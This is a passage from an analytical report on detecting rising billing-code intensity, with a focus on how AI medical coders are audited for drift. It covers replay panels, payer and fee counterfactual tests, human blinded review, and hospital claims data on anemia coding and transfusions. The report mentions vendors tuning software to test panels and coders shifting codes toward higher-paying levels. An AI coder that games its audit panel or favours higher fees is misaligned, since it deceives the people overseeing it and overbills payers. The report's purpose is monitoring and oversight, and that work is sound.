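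The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes rising severity to an aging population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient care, and calls claims that AI tools are responsible "unsubstantiated." The causes it lists should also increase the use of codes that carry no extra payment, but the fact sheet does not report those codes separately.

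Diabetes coding in private Medicare plans is evidence of the concentrated pattern. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, cites an earlier finding that the plans recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. The contracts with the highest coding intensity reported acute complications at twice the traditional Medicare rate for people of similar age, sex and Medicaid status. CMS has since given all three diabetes categories the same weight in the risk score. If the difference was due to payment, it should now shrink.

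Heavy coding in one code family does not imply heavy coding in another. Chang and colleagues found that adjusted rates of diabetes with complications ranged from 13.0 to 18.0 percent across contracts in Los Angeles County, and that the contracts ranked differently for diabetes without complications.

### When the code changes and the service does not

The size of the code family determines which changes an analyst can find. *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review* (Park and Brociner, September 2026) describes a system that the vendor Falcon Health built to help insurers choose which providers to investigate. The paper covers 1.27 million providers over ten quarters. It separates each provider's total billing from its mix of services, and groups procedure codes into clinical families. It measures change in the mix using the distance between distributions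 described in the previous section, and calls a mix stable if the distance is 0.10 or less.

One nurse practitioner's Medicare billing rose from $26.00 million to $93.38 million while the dominant code changed from Q4275 to Q4344. Both codes are for skin allografts, and the distance between the code-family mixes was only 0.001, so the amount billed needed explaining rather than the kind of service. A monitor that tracked single codes would have shown an almost complete change of practice. In another case, a provider moved from G2012 to 98016, and an official CMS list confirmed that 98016 had replaced G2012.

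Grouping by family therefore prevents false alarms from code updates, but it would also hide most selection drift. If one family holds all office visits, a practice can move every level 3 visit to level 4 without changing the family's share of visits. Park and Brociner use the family's share of dollars, which would also hardly change at a practice that bills little else. Even if drift is measured code by code, a shift of 6 percentage points gives a distance of 0.06, which would count as stable under their rule. They keep the individual codes alongside the families, and a coding monitor needs both.

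Their rankings also change quickly. Among providers eligible for review in consecutive quarters, the correlation between a provider's rank in one quarter and the next was only about 0.25, so a high rank in a single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. The researchers compared earlier versions of the scores with 83 later decisions by CMS to revoke a provider's billing rights, but only two of those concerned billing abuse or false information. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether the system detects coding problems, and the paper does not report what investigators found when they followed up the system's leads.

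### Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare

The largest comparison of coding under different payers is between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. In traditional Medicare, most diagnoses appear on claims paid by procedure, so recording an extra diagnosis usually doesn't increase the payment, whereas in Medicare Advantage it can raise the monthly payment to the plan.

Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They compared counties where private enrollment grew at different rates. When people move from one payer to the other, the county's average health stays the same, so a rise in its average risk score suggests a difference in coding. According to MedPAC's summary of the study, scores grew about 6 percent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after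 a person joined a plan, and about 2 percent faster in the second.

MedPAC itself uses a simpler method. It compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and assumes they are equally healthy on average under both payers. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. On this basis, private plans' scores were 14 percent too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10 percent for 2026. After CMS's standard cut to all plans' scores, about 4 percent remains, worth $22 billion.

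The estimate for 2023 was 17 percent. CMS had begun to phase in its new scoring model, which counts fewer codes and so could make the plans appear to have started coding less. Under the old model, the gap grew by 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024, to about 18 percent. With the new model fully in place, it would have been about 9 percent.

Insurers also differ widely from the average. Eight organizations had scores more than 20 percent above the traditional Medicare level in 2024, while about half of all organizations, with 16 percent of members, coded less than the standard cut allows for. The change of model reduced measured intensity by 11.5 points at organizations that had been 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare, compared with 5.0 points at those that had been 5 to 10 percent above, according to a poster by MedPAC (2026).

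Insurers dispute the size of the gap. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts MedPAC's 10 percent with an estimate of 1.5 to 2 percent by CMS officials. But Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the officials' figure is what remains after the standard cut, so MedPAC's comparable figure is 4 percent. They think the officials' estimate probably overstates how much the new model will reduce the gap, because it applies the model to diagnoses from 2022, before plans had any reason to adapt to it. According to Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports tighter payment rules, CMS found the same gap as MedPAC for 2022 when it used the same method.

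The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objects that MedPAC relies on outdated data. MedPAC's figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections from 2024, and it lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16 to 12 percent once it had a year of scores under the new model. However, the CMS analysis that the group prefers uses data two years older. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, argued in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS had rejected MedPAC's estimate by keeping its cut at the legal minimum. This is weak evidence, because CMS has never gone above the minimum under the current law, regardless of the estimates at the time.

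A more serious question is whether MedPAC is right to assume that people of the same age and sex are equally healthy under both payers. MedPAC cites a study that tested this with laboratory data. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often.

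*Coding intensity variation Medicare Advantage* instead infers how sick a plan's members are from their death rate, which coding cannot change. It estimates that scores were inflated by an average of 8.4 percent in 2014, and by between 1.1 and 22.2 percent across the 20 largest contracts. There is good evidence that a gap exists, but its exact size in 2026 is uncertain. None of these estimates separates the effect of software from that of chart reviews, home visits or fraud.

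### Testing one coder across payers

In the Medicare comparison, the patients, doctors and coders all differ between payers. An operator can run a much cleaner test on a single automated coder, which should give similar records similar codes whoever pays, unless the payers' rules differ.

Diagnosis codes suit this test better than visit levels, because a visit level affects the doctor's fee under most payers. Suppose a clinic has 800 patients with recurrent depression whose notes don't make clear whether the depression is mild or moderate. Half have traditional Medicare and half have Medicare Advantage. If the coder records moderate depression for 50 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, the difference is 2.9 times its standard error and would rarely occur by chance. If both groups were at 50 percent a year earlier, the coder's choices have probably drifted for one payer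 only.

This comparison works only if the records are similar, and two payers' full sets of claims usually aren't. Park and Brociner compared providers' claims to individual insurers with the same providers' Medicare claims. One provider's mix of services for an insurer hardly changed between quarters, yet it had almost nothing in common with the provider's Medicare mix (a distance of 0.999). The insurer may simply have sent different patients. An operator should therefore match encounters on the clinician, the reason for the visit, the patient's age and the month, taking these from sources other than the coder.

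Some differences between payers are legitimate. An insurer may require its own code for a service or refuse one that others accept, so the operator needs a dated list of such rules. The test should also use the codes as the coder assigned them. The AHA complains that some insurers automatically reduce higher-level claims without reading the notes, and a comparison of paid codes would mix those reductions with the coder's choices. If the operator retrains the coder on paid claims, the reductions could eventually influence those choices.

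An operator can also run the same note through the coder twice, changing only the insurer's name. If the codes differ consistently and no payer rule explains the difference, the software is responding to the payer. Nobody appears to have published either version of this test for an automated coder in use.

### When every hospital uses the same software

Comparing a hospital with its peers misses drift if they all change together. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same automated coder, and a new version raises the share of complex stays by 5 points at each of them. Their average also rises by 5 points, so every hospital keeps its percentile rank and its place on the funnel plot, and none becomes an outlier. A hospital that noticed the rise on its own chart might dismiss it after learning that its peers had seen the same rise.

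The problem remains if only some hospitals use the product. For example, the share of complex stays at 500 hospitals might average 42 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and then rise by 5 points at the 100 hospitals that use the product. A limit at the 80th percentile would still flag 100 hospitals, but about 46 of them would now be users, compared with the 20 expected by chance. A funnel plot with limits wide enough for the normal spread would flag only about one user. But if the analyst grouped the hospitals by product, users would average 5 points more than the rest, a difference almost nine times its standard error.

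MedPAC's comparison of coding in private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare has the same weakness. If automated coders recorded more diagnoses for patients in both, coding intensity could rise across Medicare while the gap stayed at 10 percent.

To sort hospitals by product, an analyst has to know who uses what, and the standard claim form has no field for it.

| Holder | Data it has | Data it usually lacks |
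|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Its customers' codes, with software versions, settings and installation dates | Codes from hospitals that use other products; final payments |
| Insurer | Claims from many hospitals for its own members | Most notes; the software behind each claim; other insurers' members |
| Multi-payer claims database | Claims from many hospitals and insurers | Notes; the software behind each claim |
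| CMS | Traditional Medicare claims and private plans' records of care | The software behind each claim; commercial claims |

MedPAC warns that the plans' records of care are incomplete. Only the vendor can routinely link a change in codes to a new version across all its customers. But it may have little commercial reason to publish the result, and its contracts may not allow it to pool customers' data. CMS or the operator of a claims database could do the same analysis with a list of each vendor's customers and installation dates. Without that list, an insurer can still look for hospitals where the same codes rise in the same month, which may point to a shared update.

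## Testing the coder on a fixed set of notes

Codes on live claims always reflect other factors besides the coder's choices, such as different patients, longer notes or another payer's rules. An operator with direct access to the software can control for these factors by running the old and new versions of the coder on the same stored notes and comparing the codes. Any consistent difference must then come from the software.

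### Building the panel

The operator should draw the test panel in strata, with a fixed number of notes for each kind of ambiguous case and a smaller group of clear cases as a control. A random sample of visits makes a poor panel because it can contain too many clear cases. If 30 percent of visits are ambiguous, about 700 of every 1,000 notes support only one code, and those notes can reveal errors but not selection drift.

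Two coders can find ambiguous notes by coding a larger pool separately and comparing their codes. Nassar and colleagues sorted their development notes in this way, by whether their expert and the professional coders agreed. Some of the disagreements were probably mistakes, so a third coder should confirm that both codes are defensible before a note is added to the panel. The notes with disagreements were shorter on average (451 words, against 543), which suggests that a panel of long, careful notes would contain too few ambiguous cases.

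The operator should choose the notes without using the old version's codes. If the operator picked only visits that the old version had coded as level 3, any change between levels 3 and 4 could only be from 3 to 4.

The operator then freezes everything the coder reads about each visit, including the note, the patient's age and the orders. The prompt, the rule checks and any database of worked examples belong to the software, so they should change with the version. Each version codes the whole panel without submitting claims, and the operator records whether each new code is higher than, lower than or the same as the old one.

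For visit levels, it is obvious which code is higher. For diagnoses, the operator can add up the payment weights of each note's codes under one fixed scoring model and compare the totals. Changes that don't affect the total, such as left knee pain becoming right knee pain, go on a separate list.

### The test on 1,000 notes

Suppose a panel contains 1,000 office visits, and each version codes every one as level 3 or level 4.

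| | New version: level 4 | New version: level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version: level 4** | 432 | 18 |
| **Old version: level 3** | 42 | 508 |

The versions disagree on 60 notes. The new one coded 42 of them higher and 18 lower, so its share of level 4 codes is 47.4 percent instead of 45.0. The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the notes whose code changed:

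z = (up − down) ÷ √(up + down) = (42 − 18) ÷ √60 ≈ 3.1

If the new version had no tendency in either direction, each change would be as likely to go up as down, and an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 trials. With fewer than about 25 changes, an analyst should calculate the exact binomial probability instead of using z.

An analyst who ignored the pairing would compare 47.4 percent with 45.0 percent as though they came from two separate samples:

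z = 0.024 ÷ √(2 × 0.462 × 0.538 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1

Chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than a quarter of the time, so the analyst would probably dismiss the change.

The second formula allows for the possibility that the new version happened to receive more complex visits. With two separate samples of 1,000 notes, that kind of chance variation typically shifts the difference by about 22 notes. It can't occur on a fixed panel, because both versions code the same notes. Chance then affects only the 60 changed notes, and it typically shifts the difference by √60, or about 8 notes. To reach a z of 3.1 with separate samples, the operator would need about 8,300 notes for each version.

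Pairing helps more when the versions agree more often. It would have helped very little if they had disagreed on half of the panel, but consecutive versions of the same product should agree on most notes.

Shing and colleagues scored the same 1,093 encounters with and without style instructions, but they used a test for separate samples and so lost the advantage of comparing the same notes. This did no harm because even their smallest improvement, 6.7 points of F1, was about five times its standard error. A difference of 2 points, which would be more typical of a routine software update, would have been only 1.5 times its standard error and might have looked like chance.

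McNemar's test assumes that the codes on each note change independently of those on other notes. But doctors reuse phrases, so a new version of the coder that processes one stock sentence differently could change the codes on twenty of a doctor's notes at once. The panel should therefore include only a few notes from each doctor.

### From the panel to live claims

The panel contains far more ambiguous cases than live claims do, so the rise of 2.4 points does not apply directly to the practice's billing. The operator has to weight each stratum by its share of live visits. Suppose the changes break down like this:

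| Notes | Number | Up | Down | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous chronic illness | 400 | 30 | 10 | +5 points |
| Ambiguous injury | 400 | 12 | 8 | +1 point |
| Clear cases | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If chronic illness makes up three quarters of the practice's ambiguous visits and injuries the rest, q rises by 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1, or 4 points. With 30,000 ambiguous visits a year, that means 1,200 more visits coded at level 4, worth an extra $48,504 at 2026 Medicare rates. The coding of clear cases did not change, which indicates that the new version is choosing differently in ambiguous cases rather than making new errors.

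A purely random panel of 1,000 notes would have contained only 300 ambiguous ones. At the same rates of change, about 19 codes would have gone up and 7 down, and z would have been about 2.3 instead of 3.1.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss slow drift, for the same reason a rolling baseline can. Suppose each of five releases moves 34 codes up and 26 down, so that z is only 1.0 for each release. If no note changes twice, the fifth release differs from the original by 170 codes up and 130 down, and z is 2.3. The operator should keep the original version's codes and test every release against them as well.

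### Repeated runs

A language model can change its answer even when its version stays the same, so some of the 60 changes may be ordinary variation. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) measured this variation on descriptions of laboratory data. The system filled in 28,257 fields three times with the same model. Its precision and recall hardly changed, but only 93.5 percent of the fields received the same answer in all three runs, compared with 88.4 percent for a simpler baseline. At that rate, two runs would differ on average on at least 43 of every 1,000 fields.

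If a clinical coder varied as much, ordinary variation could account for most of the 60 changes, but it would not explain why more than twice as many went up as down. Such variation mainly makes drift harder to detect. If a less stable coder had made 20 more changes in each direction, the count would have been 62 up and 38 down, and z would have dropped to 2.4.

The operator can check the assumption by running the old version twice on the panel. Between the two runs, about as many codes should move up as down. Running each version five times and comparing how often each note receives the higher code reduces the noise further. For a coder that takes a majority vote, one run means the whole vote, because the vote produces the code on a claim.

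### Changing only the payer or the fee

The operator can use the same panel to test whether payment influences the coder's choice of codes. In this payer test, the operator keeps the coder's version fixed and changes only the insurer's name in each record.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used this design on ten models that rated how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. The models rated each case as written, then again with one added phrase, for example that the patient was uninsured. The prompt told them to ignore insurance and other nonclinical facts. Across all the phrases, Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, still changed its rating 16.02 percent of the time, compared with 5.27 percent for a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases. Neither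 larger models nor those built for medicine were consistently steadier. Instructing an automated coder to ignore the payer is therefore weak evidence that the payer doesn't affect its codes.

Aljohani and colleagues compared each altered case with one that had no added phrase, so some changes may have come from the presence of extra text rather than its meaning. A billing test can avoid this by naming an insurer in both copies, such as traditional Medicare in one and a Medicare Advantage plan in the other. The operator should also remove other clues to the payer from the note and leave out visits where the two insurers' rules differ.

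To test whether fees affect code selection, the operator could run the panel three times, once without prices, once with the true prices, and once with the prices of levels 3 and 4 swapped. If the coder chooses level 4 more often with the true prices than without prices, and less often with the swapped ones, it is favoring the level with the higher fee. If its choices shift in the same direction with both price lists, it is probably reacting to the added text.

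No one appears to have published a payer or fee test of a billing coder. A good result would not rule out other causes of drift. For example, one-sided corrections during retraining could raise q equally for every payer.

### Which habit changed

The replay shows the size and direction of a shift but not the coding habit behind it. To identify the habit, the operator could score each version's codes with the style rubric Shing and colleagues developed. If only the visit-level score rises, the new version tends to choose higher visit levels. A rise in the score for inferring diagnoses would mean it has begun to code conditions the doctor did not name.

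Average scores can miss many differences, as they did with the two human teams whose profiles were nearly identical. Comparing scores note by note should be more sensitive. A language model does the scoring, and the operator has to freeze that model too, or a change in the scorer will look like a change in the coder.

### Human coders as a yardstick

A replay tests only the software. To find out how much of a rise in live claims came from changes in the notes, an operator can ask people to recode a sample of notes from before and after the rise.

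*Building an Audit Process That Actually Reflects Reality* (Geretz, 2026), a guide from the coding vendor Nym Health, advises operators to hide from reviewers whether a person or the software assigned a code. Reviewers should also have the same documentation cutoff as the software, since a test result that arrived later could justify a different code. To measure drift, operators should also hide the visit dates and shuffle the old and new notes into one batch, so that any change in the reviewers' habits since the first period affects both groups equally.

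Suppose the software coded 45 percent of January's visits and 51 percent of December's at level 4, while the blinded reviewers chose level 4 for 44 and 45 percent of the same visits. Then 1 point of the 6-point rise comes from the patients or their notes, and the other 5 come from the software. If the reviewers and the software disagree on one visit in five, reviewing 1,000 notes from each month gives the 5-point estimate a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People have to read this many notes, 2,000 in all, because human coders disagree with the software much more often than two versions of the software disagree with each other.

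A second method is to send a random share of live cases to human coders who don't see the software's suggestion. Random selection makes the two groups of patients similar, so a change in illness, documentation or official rules should affect both. A growing gap between the groups' codes therefore suggests that the software or the human coders have changed how they code. At a practice with 2,000 visits a month, a 5 percent share provides 100 human-coded visits a month. Detecting a 6-point change in the gap after a software update would take about six months of data from before the update and another six from after it.

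The cases that people already code are unsuitable for this test, because the software sends people the cases where its coding is least certain. *What is autonomous coding* (Rachetta, 2024), an article on 3M's website, describes a process in which the customer decides what share of the visits that could be automated stop for human review, then compares the coder's changes with the software's codes. This would be close to the random test if those visits were chosen at random, but Rachetta does not say whether they are. Coders who start from the software's answer may also accept a code they would not have chosen themselves.

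### Comparing the recording with the note

None of these tests shows whether the note is a fair account of the visit. If an ambient scribe drafted the note, an auditor can compare the draft with the audio. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, propose random audits of this kind to detect "chart-stuffing," which means adding material that makes a note look more complex.

The auditor would check the recording for each statement in the signed note that affects the code. If the doctor discussed a second illness and the scribe wrote it down, the note is fuller but accurate. If nobody mentioned that illness, the scribe may have invented it or copied it from an older note.

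A statement can be true even if the recording doesn't mention it, because doctors read test results before a visit and examine patients without describing what they find. The auditor would need to check the record system's access log before rejecting a statement that the doctor had reviewed a result.

Often there is no recording to check. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent assessment, and that collecting patient data creates privacy risks. An operator could ask the vendor to keep a small random sample of recordings for a fixed period, with the patients' consent. There is usually no audio from before the scribe was introduced, but recording some visits where the doctor still writes the note would provide a comparison.

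### How these tests can go wrong

A fixed panel of notes gradually stops resembling current notes. Notes written before the scribes were introduced are shorter, and a new version of the coder might code them as before while choosing higher codes for the longer notes that doctors now sign. Official code updates can also make an old answer wrong. At each release, the operator can add a new group of notes from visits that the outgoing version coded the month before, and keep the original panel to measure the total change. Notes affected by a rule change need to be counted separately.

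This should happen before the vendor retires the old version. Afterward, its stored codes can still be compared, but nobody can run it on new notes.

Vendors may also tune their software to the panel, sometimes unintentionally. The database ProFees used for its worked examples included visits from its own test set. If a hosted product processes the panel, the vendor's servers receive the notes at the first replay. The outgoing version's routine cases can also help detect tuning, because its codes are already in the log and nothing marks those visits as test material. If the panel shows no drift but these visits show a clear upward shift, the operator should suspect tuning.

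Human reviewers' coding drifts too, especially if they see the software's codes every day. To check for this, an operator can slip 200 notes that the reviewers coded a year earlier into each batch and compare the old and new codes with McNemar's test. If the reviewers now code 25 of those notes higher and 9 lower, z is 2.7, and their standard has probably changed.

Some vendors may update their software without telling customers, so the operator should replay the panel every month, not only after announced releases. The operator should check the total number of changes as well as their direction. If two runs of one version normally differ on about 43 notes, 80 differences in a monthly replay suggest an update, even if 40 codes went up and 40 went down.

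### Professional guidance and actual use

No operator, vendor or insurer appears to have published results in 2025 or 2026 from running a fixed set of notes through successive versions of a clinical coder, and no public contract appears to require such tests. Vendors may well run them privately, since rerunning old cases before a release is standard in software development. In the closest published experiment, Shing and colleagues kept the notes fixed and changed the coder's instructions.

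The available guidance focuses on accuracy. MDaudit's *7 Best Practices for Auditing Autonomous Coding Systems in Healthcare* (2026), from a company that sells auditing software, comes closest to a replay. It recommends testing a coder on historical cases before it goes live, comparing it with certified coders both before and after launch, and sampling more heavily after a new release. It also advises operators to track the distribution of codes over time and contractually require vendors to be open about updates and retraining. But it compares the software with human coders, not with the software's previous version. It also favors samples weighted toward expensive and complex cases, which help find costly errors but cannot be used to estimate q unless the operator corrects for the weighting.

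*A Framework to Follow Before Automating Medical Coding*, written by a Nym employee in the Journal of AHIMA, advises health systems to decide on the audit method, its frequency and who is responsible before the software goes live. The contract should specify the accuracy rate and how the vendor calculates it. Geretz adds that operators should validate the effect of changes in configuration, coding rules or documentation. Nym Health's *Autonomous Coding Defining and Measuring Accuracy* (2026) reports that AHIMA and AAPC, a coders' professional body, both point to a threshold of 95 percent. Both versions in the 1,000-note example could meet that threshold, because all 60 changes might be between defensible codes.

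*3 valuable takeaways on relieving clinician burdens through autonomous coding*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recommends contractual guarantees for accuracy, turnaround time and the share of cases the software codes on its own. A guarantee on that share could cause drift if the vendor lowered the confidence threshold to meet it.

Others have called for oversight of AI coding without specifying a test. IFHIMA's *AI Position Paper* (2025), from the international federation of health information associations, calls for ongoing monitoring for "drift, error and non-compliance." AAPC reported that speakers at a 2025 auditing conference expected coders to spend more time checking AI output. *Governance, Not Data* (Abdelfrag and Bukhari, 2026), a preprint about Saudi Arabia's national claims platform, proposes a coding audit independent of the coding AI. A regulator could base such an audit on its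 own panel of notes and require vendors to run each release on it, but it would have to replace the notes regularly once vendors had seen them.

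## Whether added hospital diagnoses match the care given

An insurer can't rerun a hospital's software and rarely sees the notes, but it can compare the diagnoses and procedures listed on hospital claims. Sicker patients usually need more treatment, so if coded severity rises and treatment doesn't, this discordance suggests that the coding has changed more than the patients have.

An analyst can work out how much extra treatment to expect:

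expected rise in treatment = rise in the coded share × share of coded patients treated at the start

Suppose a hospital codes a complication in 10 percent of stays and gives half of those patients a certain drug. If the coded share rises to 14 percent and the added patients are as ill as the earlier ones, use of the drug should rise from 5 to 7 percent of stays. If drug use remains at 5 percent, the added patients may have a milder form of the complication or not have it at all, or doctors may have begun to treat it differently. Comparing coding with drug use can't by itself show which explanation is right.

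### Severity was rising before generative AI

Hospitals reported more severe illness every year well before they had language models, so an effect of AI has to show up as growth beyond that trend. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), the number of Medicare stays in the top severity tier rose 19 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, while total stays fell 5 percent. Top-tier stays made up 40 percent of the total in 2019, which implies a share of about 32 percent in 2014 and an average gain of 1.6 percentage points a year. Of the top-tier stays, 54 percent reached that tier because of a single diagnosis. For pneumonia, reporting one major complication instead of a minor one raised the payment from $5,691 to $8,505.

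The inspectors measured care by length of stay. The average top-tier stay fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days, and they reasoned that sicker patients would have stayed longer, so billing practices had probably changed. A five-day stay is longer than the middle-tier average of 4.7 days but shorter than the top-tier average, so moving it up a tier does lower both averages. But stays in groups without severity tiers, where nobody can be reclassified, also became about 0.3 days shorter. Hospitals may have been discharging everyone sooner, in which case length of stay was a poor guide to how sick the patients were.

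HFMA (2021) reported that CMS disagreed with the inspectors and did not intend to carry out the targeted reviews they recommended. The AHA objected that the inspectors had not accounted for the growing complexity of care.

Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in the RAND-led study *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, adjusted for more differences between patients. They used 37.9 million discharges from five states between 2011 and 2019. For each diagnosis group, they used data from a base year to estimate how a patient's age, sex, race, insurer, earlier illnesses, length of stay and hospital predicted a top-tier code, then applied the same relationships to later patients. Top-tier discharges rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, or 41 percent, whereas the model predicted a rise to 19.4, or 13 percent.

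Crespin and colleagues call the other two thirds of the growth, worth $14.6 billion in 2019, the upper bound on upcoding. They count any systematic move to higher severity as upcoding, even when the coding is accurate, so their estimate is closer to a measure of coding intensity. The estimate may also be too low, because their index of earlier illnesses comes from coded diagnoses and rose by 14 percent from 2011 to 2015 and by 19 percent from 2016 to 2019. If heavier coding caused some of that rise, the model predicted too many top-tier stays and left too few unexplained.

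Some codes changed very quickly even then. Acute on chronic diastolic heart failure (I50.33) rose from 2.7 percent of heart failure discharges in 2016 to 20.6 percent in 2019. A steep rise in one diagnosis is therefore not, by itself, a sign of generative AI use.

### The Blue Health Intelligence study

Wennberg and colleagues looked for discordance in hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans with about 62 million members, covering April 2022 to March 2025. They work at Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) describes as an independent licensee of Blue Cross Blue Shield. They separated the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew fastest from the rest.

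| Quarter | Fastest-growing tenth | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Q2 2023 | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| Q2 2024 | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| Q1 2025 | 59.8% | 55.4% |

Over the whole period, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points in the first group and 4.2 in the second. Part of both increases is seasonal, since the data start in spring and end in winter. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025, the share rose by 9.5 points in the first group and 2.0 in the second.

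Inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that increase to coding intensity without a matching increase in care. However, they calculated the cost of the shift between tiers without taking treatment into account, and they compared coding with treatment for only one diagnosis, acute posthemorrhagic anemia (D62), in women giving birth.

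This anemia follows heavy bleeding, and doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which is easy to find in claims. For this comparison, the researchers regrouped the hospitals, separating those where the share of maternity stays coded with this anemia grew by at least 30 percent from the rest.

| | Q2 2022 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast-growing anemia coding** | | |
| Stays with coded anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
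| Stays with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Coded cases per transfusion | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| **Other hospitals** | | |
| Stays with coded anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Stays with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Coded cases per transfusion | 7.2 | 7.5 |

If all transfusions went to patients with coded anemia, 20 percent of the coded patients in the first group received one in 2022. At that rate, transfusions should have reached about 2.5 percent of stays by 2025. They actually rose by 0.4 points, which would account for about 2 points of the 8.3-point rise in coded anemia. Roughly three quarters of the rise had no matching increase in transfusions.

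The anemia group is much larger than a tenth of hospitals. Coded anemia rose from 6.8 to 9.3 percent of maternity stays across both groups, which is possible only if the fast-growing hospitals handled about 28 percent of those stays. The transfusion result therefore doesn't describe the fastest-growing tenth in the first comparison, although the anemia group probably overlaps with that tenth.

One Blue Cross plan also audited maternity charts at a hospital system among the largest national outliers. From 2022 to 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays coded D62 rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. The plan's reviewers, working with an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, about 19 of every 100 maternity patients had an anemia code the reviewers would reject, and fewer than 5 had one they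 would accept. Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many charts the plan read, how it chose them, or which criteria it applied.

### The September analysis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, published a second analysis of inpatient claims in September 2026. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that the share of cases billed as medically complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025. These shares are lower than the March study's, probably because the association used a different definition or included stays that have only one payment tier.

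*AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026, Reuters) reported that the shift cost the Blue Cross companies an estimated $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, which *There's another reason to scoff at AI* (Digital Trends) attributed to more than 55,000 additional complex cases at about $11,800 each.

The association's main clinical example was major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, coded diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent in these patients, and those of acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, rose 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also increased, but transfusions did not. Digital Trends reported that intensive care use, repeat operations and lengths of stay were also similar or lower at the hospitals where coding grew fastest. This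 is a broader test than the one in maternity care, because a patient with a serious complication would probably need at least one of these. Better surgical technique could still reduce all of them while patients became sicker.

The overall increase is similar to earlier increases. It rose three points in just under three years, or 1.1 points a year. The inspectors' figures imply 1.6 points a year in Medicare before the pandemic. For private plans, Crespin and colleagues estimated that an extra 5.5 percent of discharges had moved into the top tier by 2019, or about 0.7 points a year, after adjusting for differences among patients. The comparison is rough because the older studies counted only the top tier and mostly covered other patients, but it shows no clear acceleration.

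The fastest-growing tenth in the March study gained almost 5 points a year, far above either average. But every period has a fastest-growing tenth. To find out whether this one is exceptional, an analyst would have to measure the growth of the fastest-growing tenth in years before 2020 in the same way.

### Groups chosen by their growth

Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by the outcome they were studying, which exaggerates differences. They included hospitals with as few as 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter. At that size, the complex share would typically differ by about 11 percentage points between two quarters by chance alone, so some hospitals will have entered the fastest-growing tenth by luck.

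Luck probably explains little of the rise for the group as a whole, because the hospitals' share rose in ten of the eleven steps from one quarter to the next. If the rise came only from an unusually low first quarter and an unusually high last one, the share would have been flat in between.

Low starting rates are a bigger problem, especially for anemia. A hospital that went from 3 to 4 percent counted as fast-growing because its rate rose by a third, while one that went from 9 to 11 percent did not. The fast-growing hospitals began with half the others' rate of coded anemia but gave almost three quarters as many transfusions, so they may have been missing cases at first.

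*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports vendors' general argument that AI-assisted coding can correct years of under-documentation. If that were the whole explanation, the fast-growing hospitals should have caught up with the others and then leveled off. At the others' final ratio of 7.5 coded cases per transfusion, their coded anemia would have reached about 9 percent, but it reached 12.3 percent. Catching up could therefore account for roughly 5 points of the 8.3-point rise, leaving more than 3 points beyond the other hospitals' practice. In the comparison of all complex stays, the fastest-growing tenth also passed the other hospitals at the end of 2023 and kept rising.

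The other hospitals' ratio may be wrong too, since they may also have been missing cases. Comparing hospitals can show that some now code more anemia per transfusion, but only the patients' records can show which hospitals are coding correctly.

### Anemia without a transfusion

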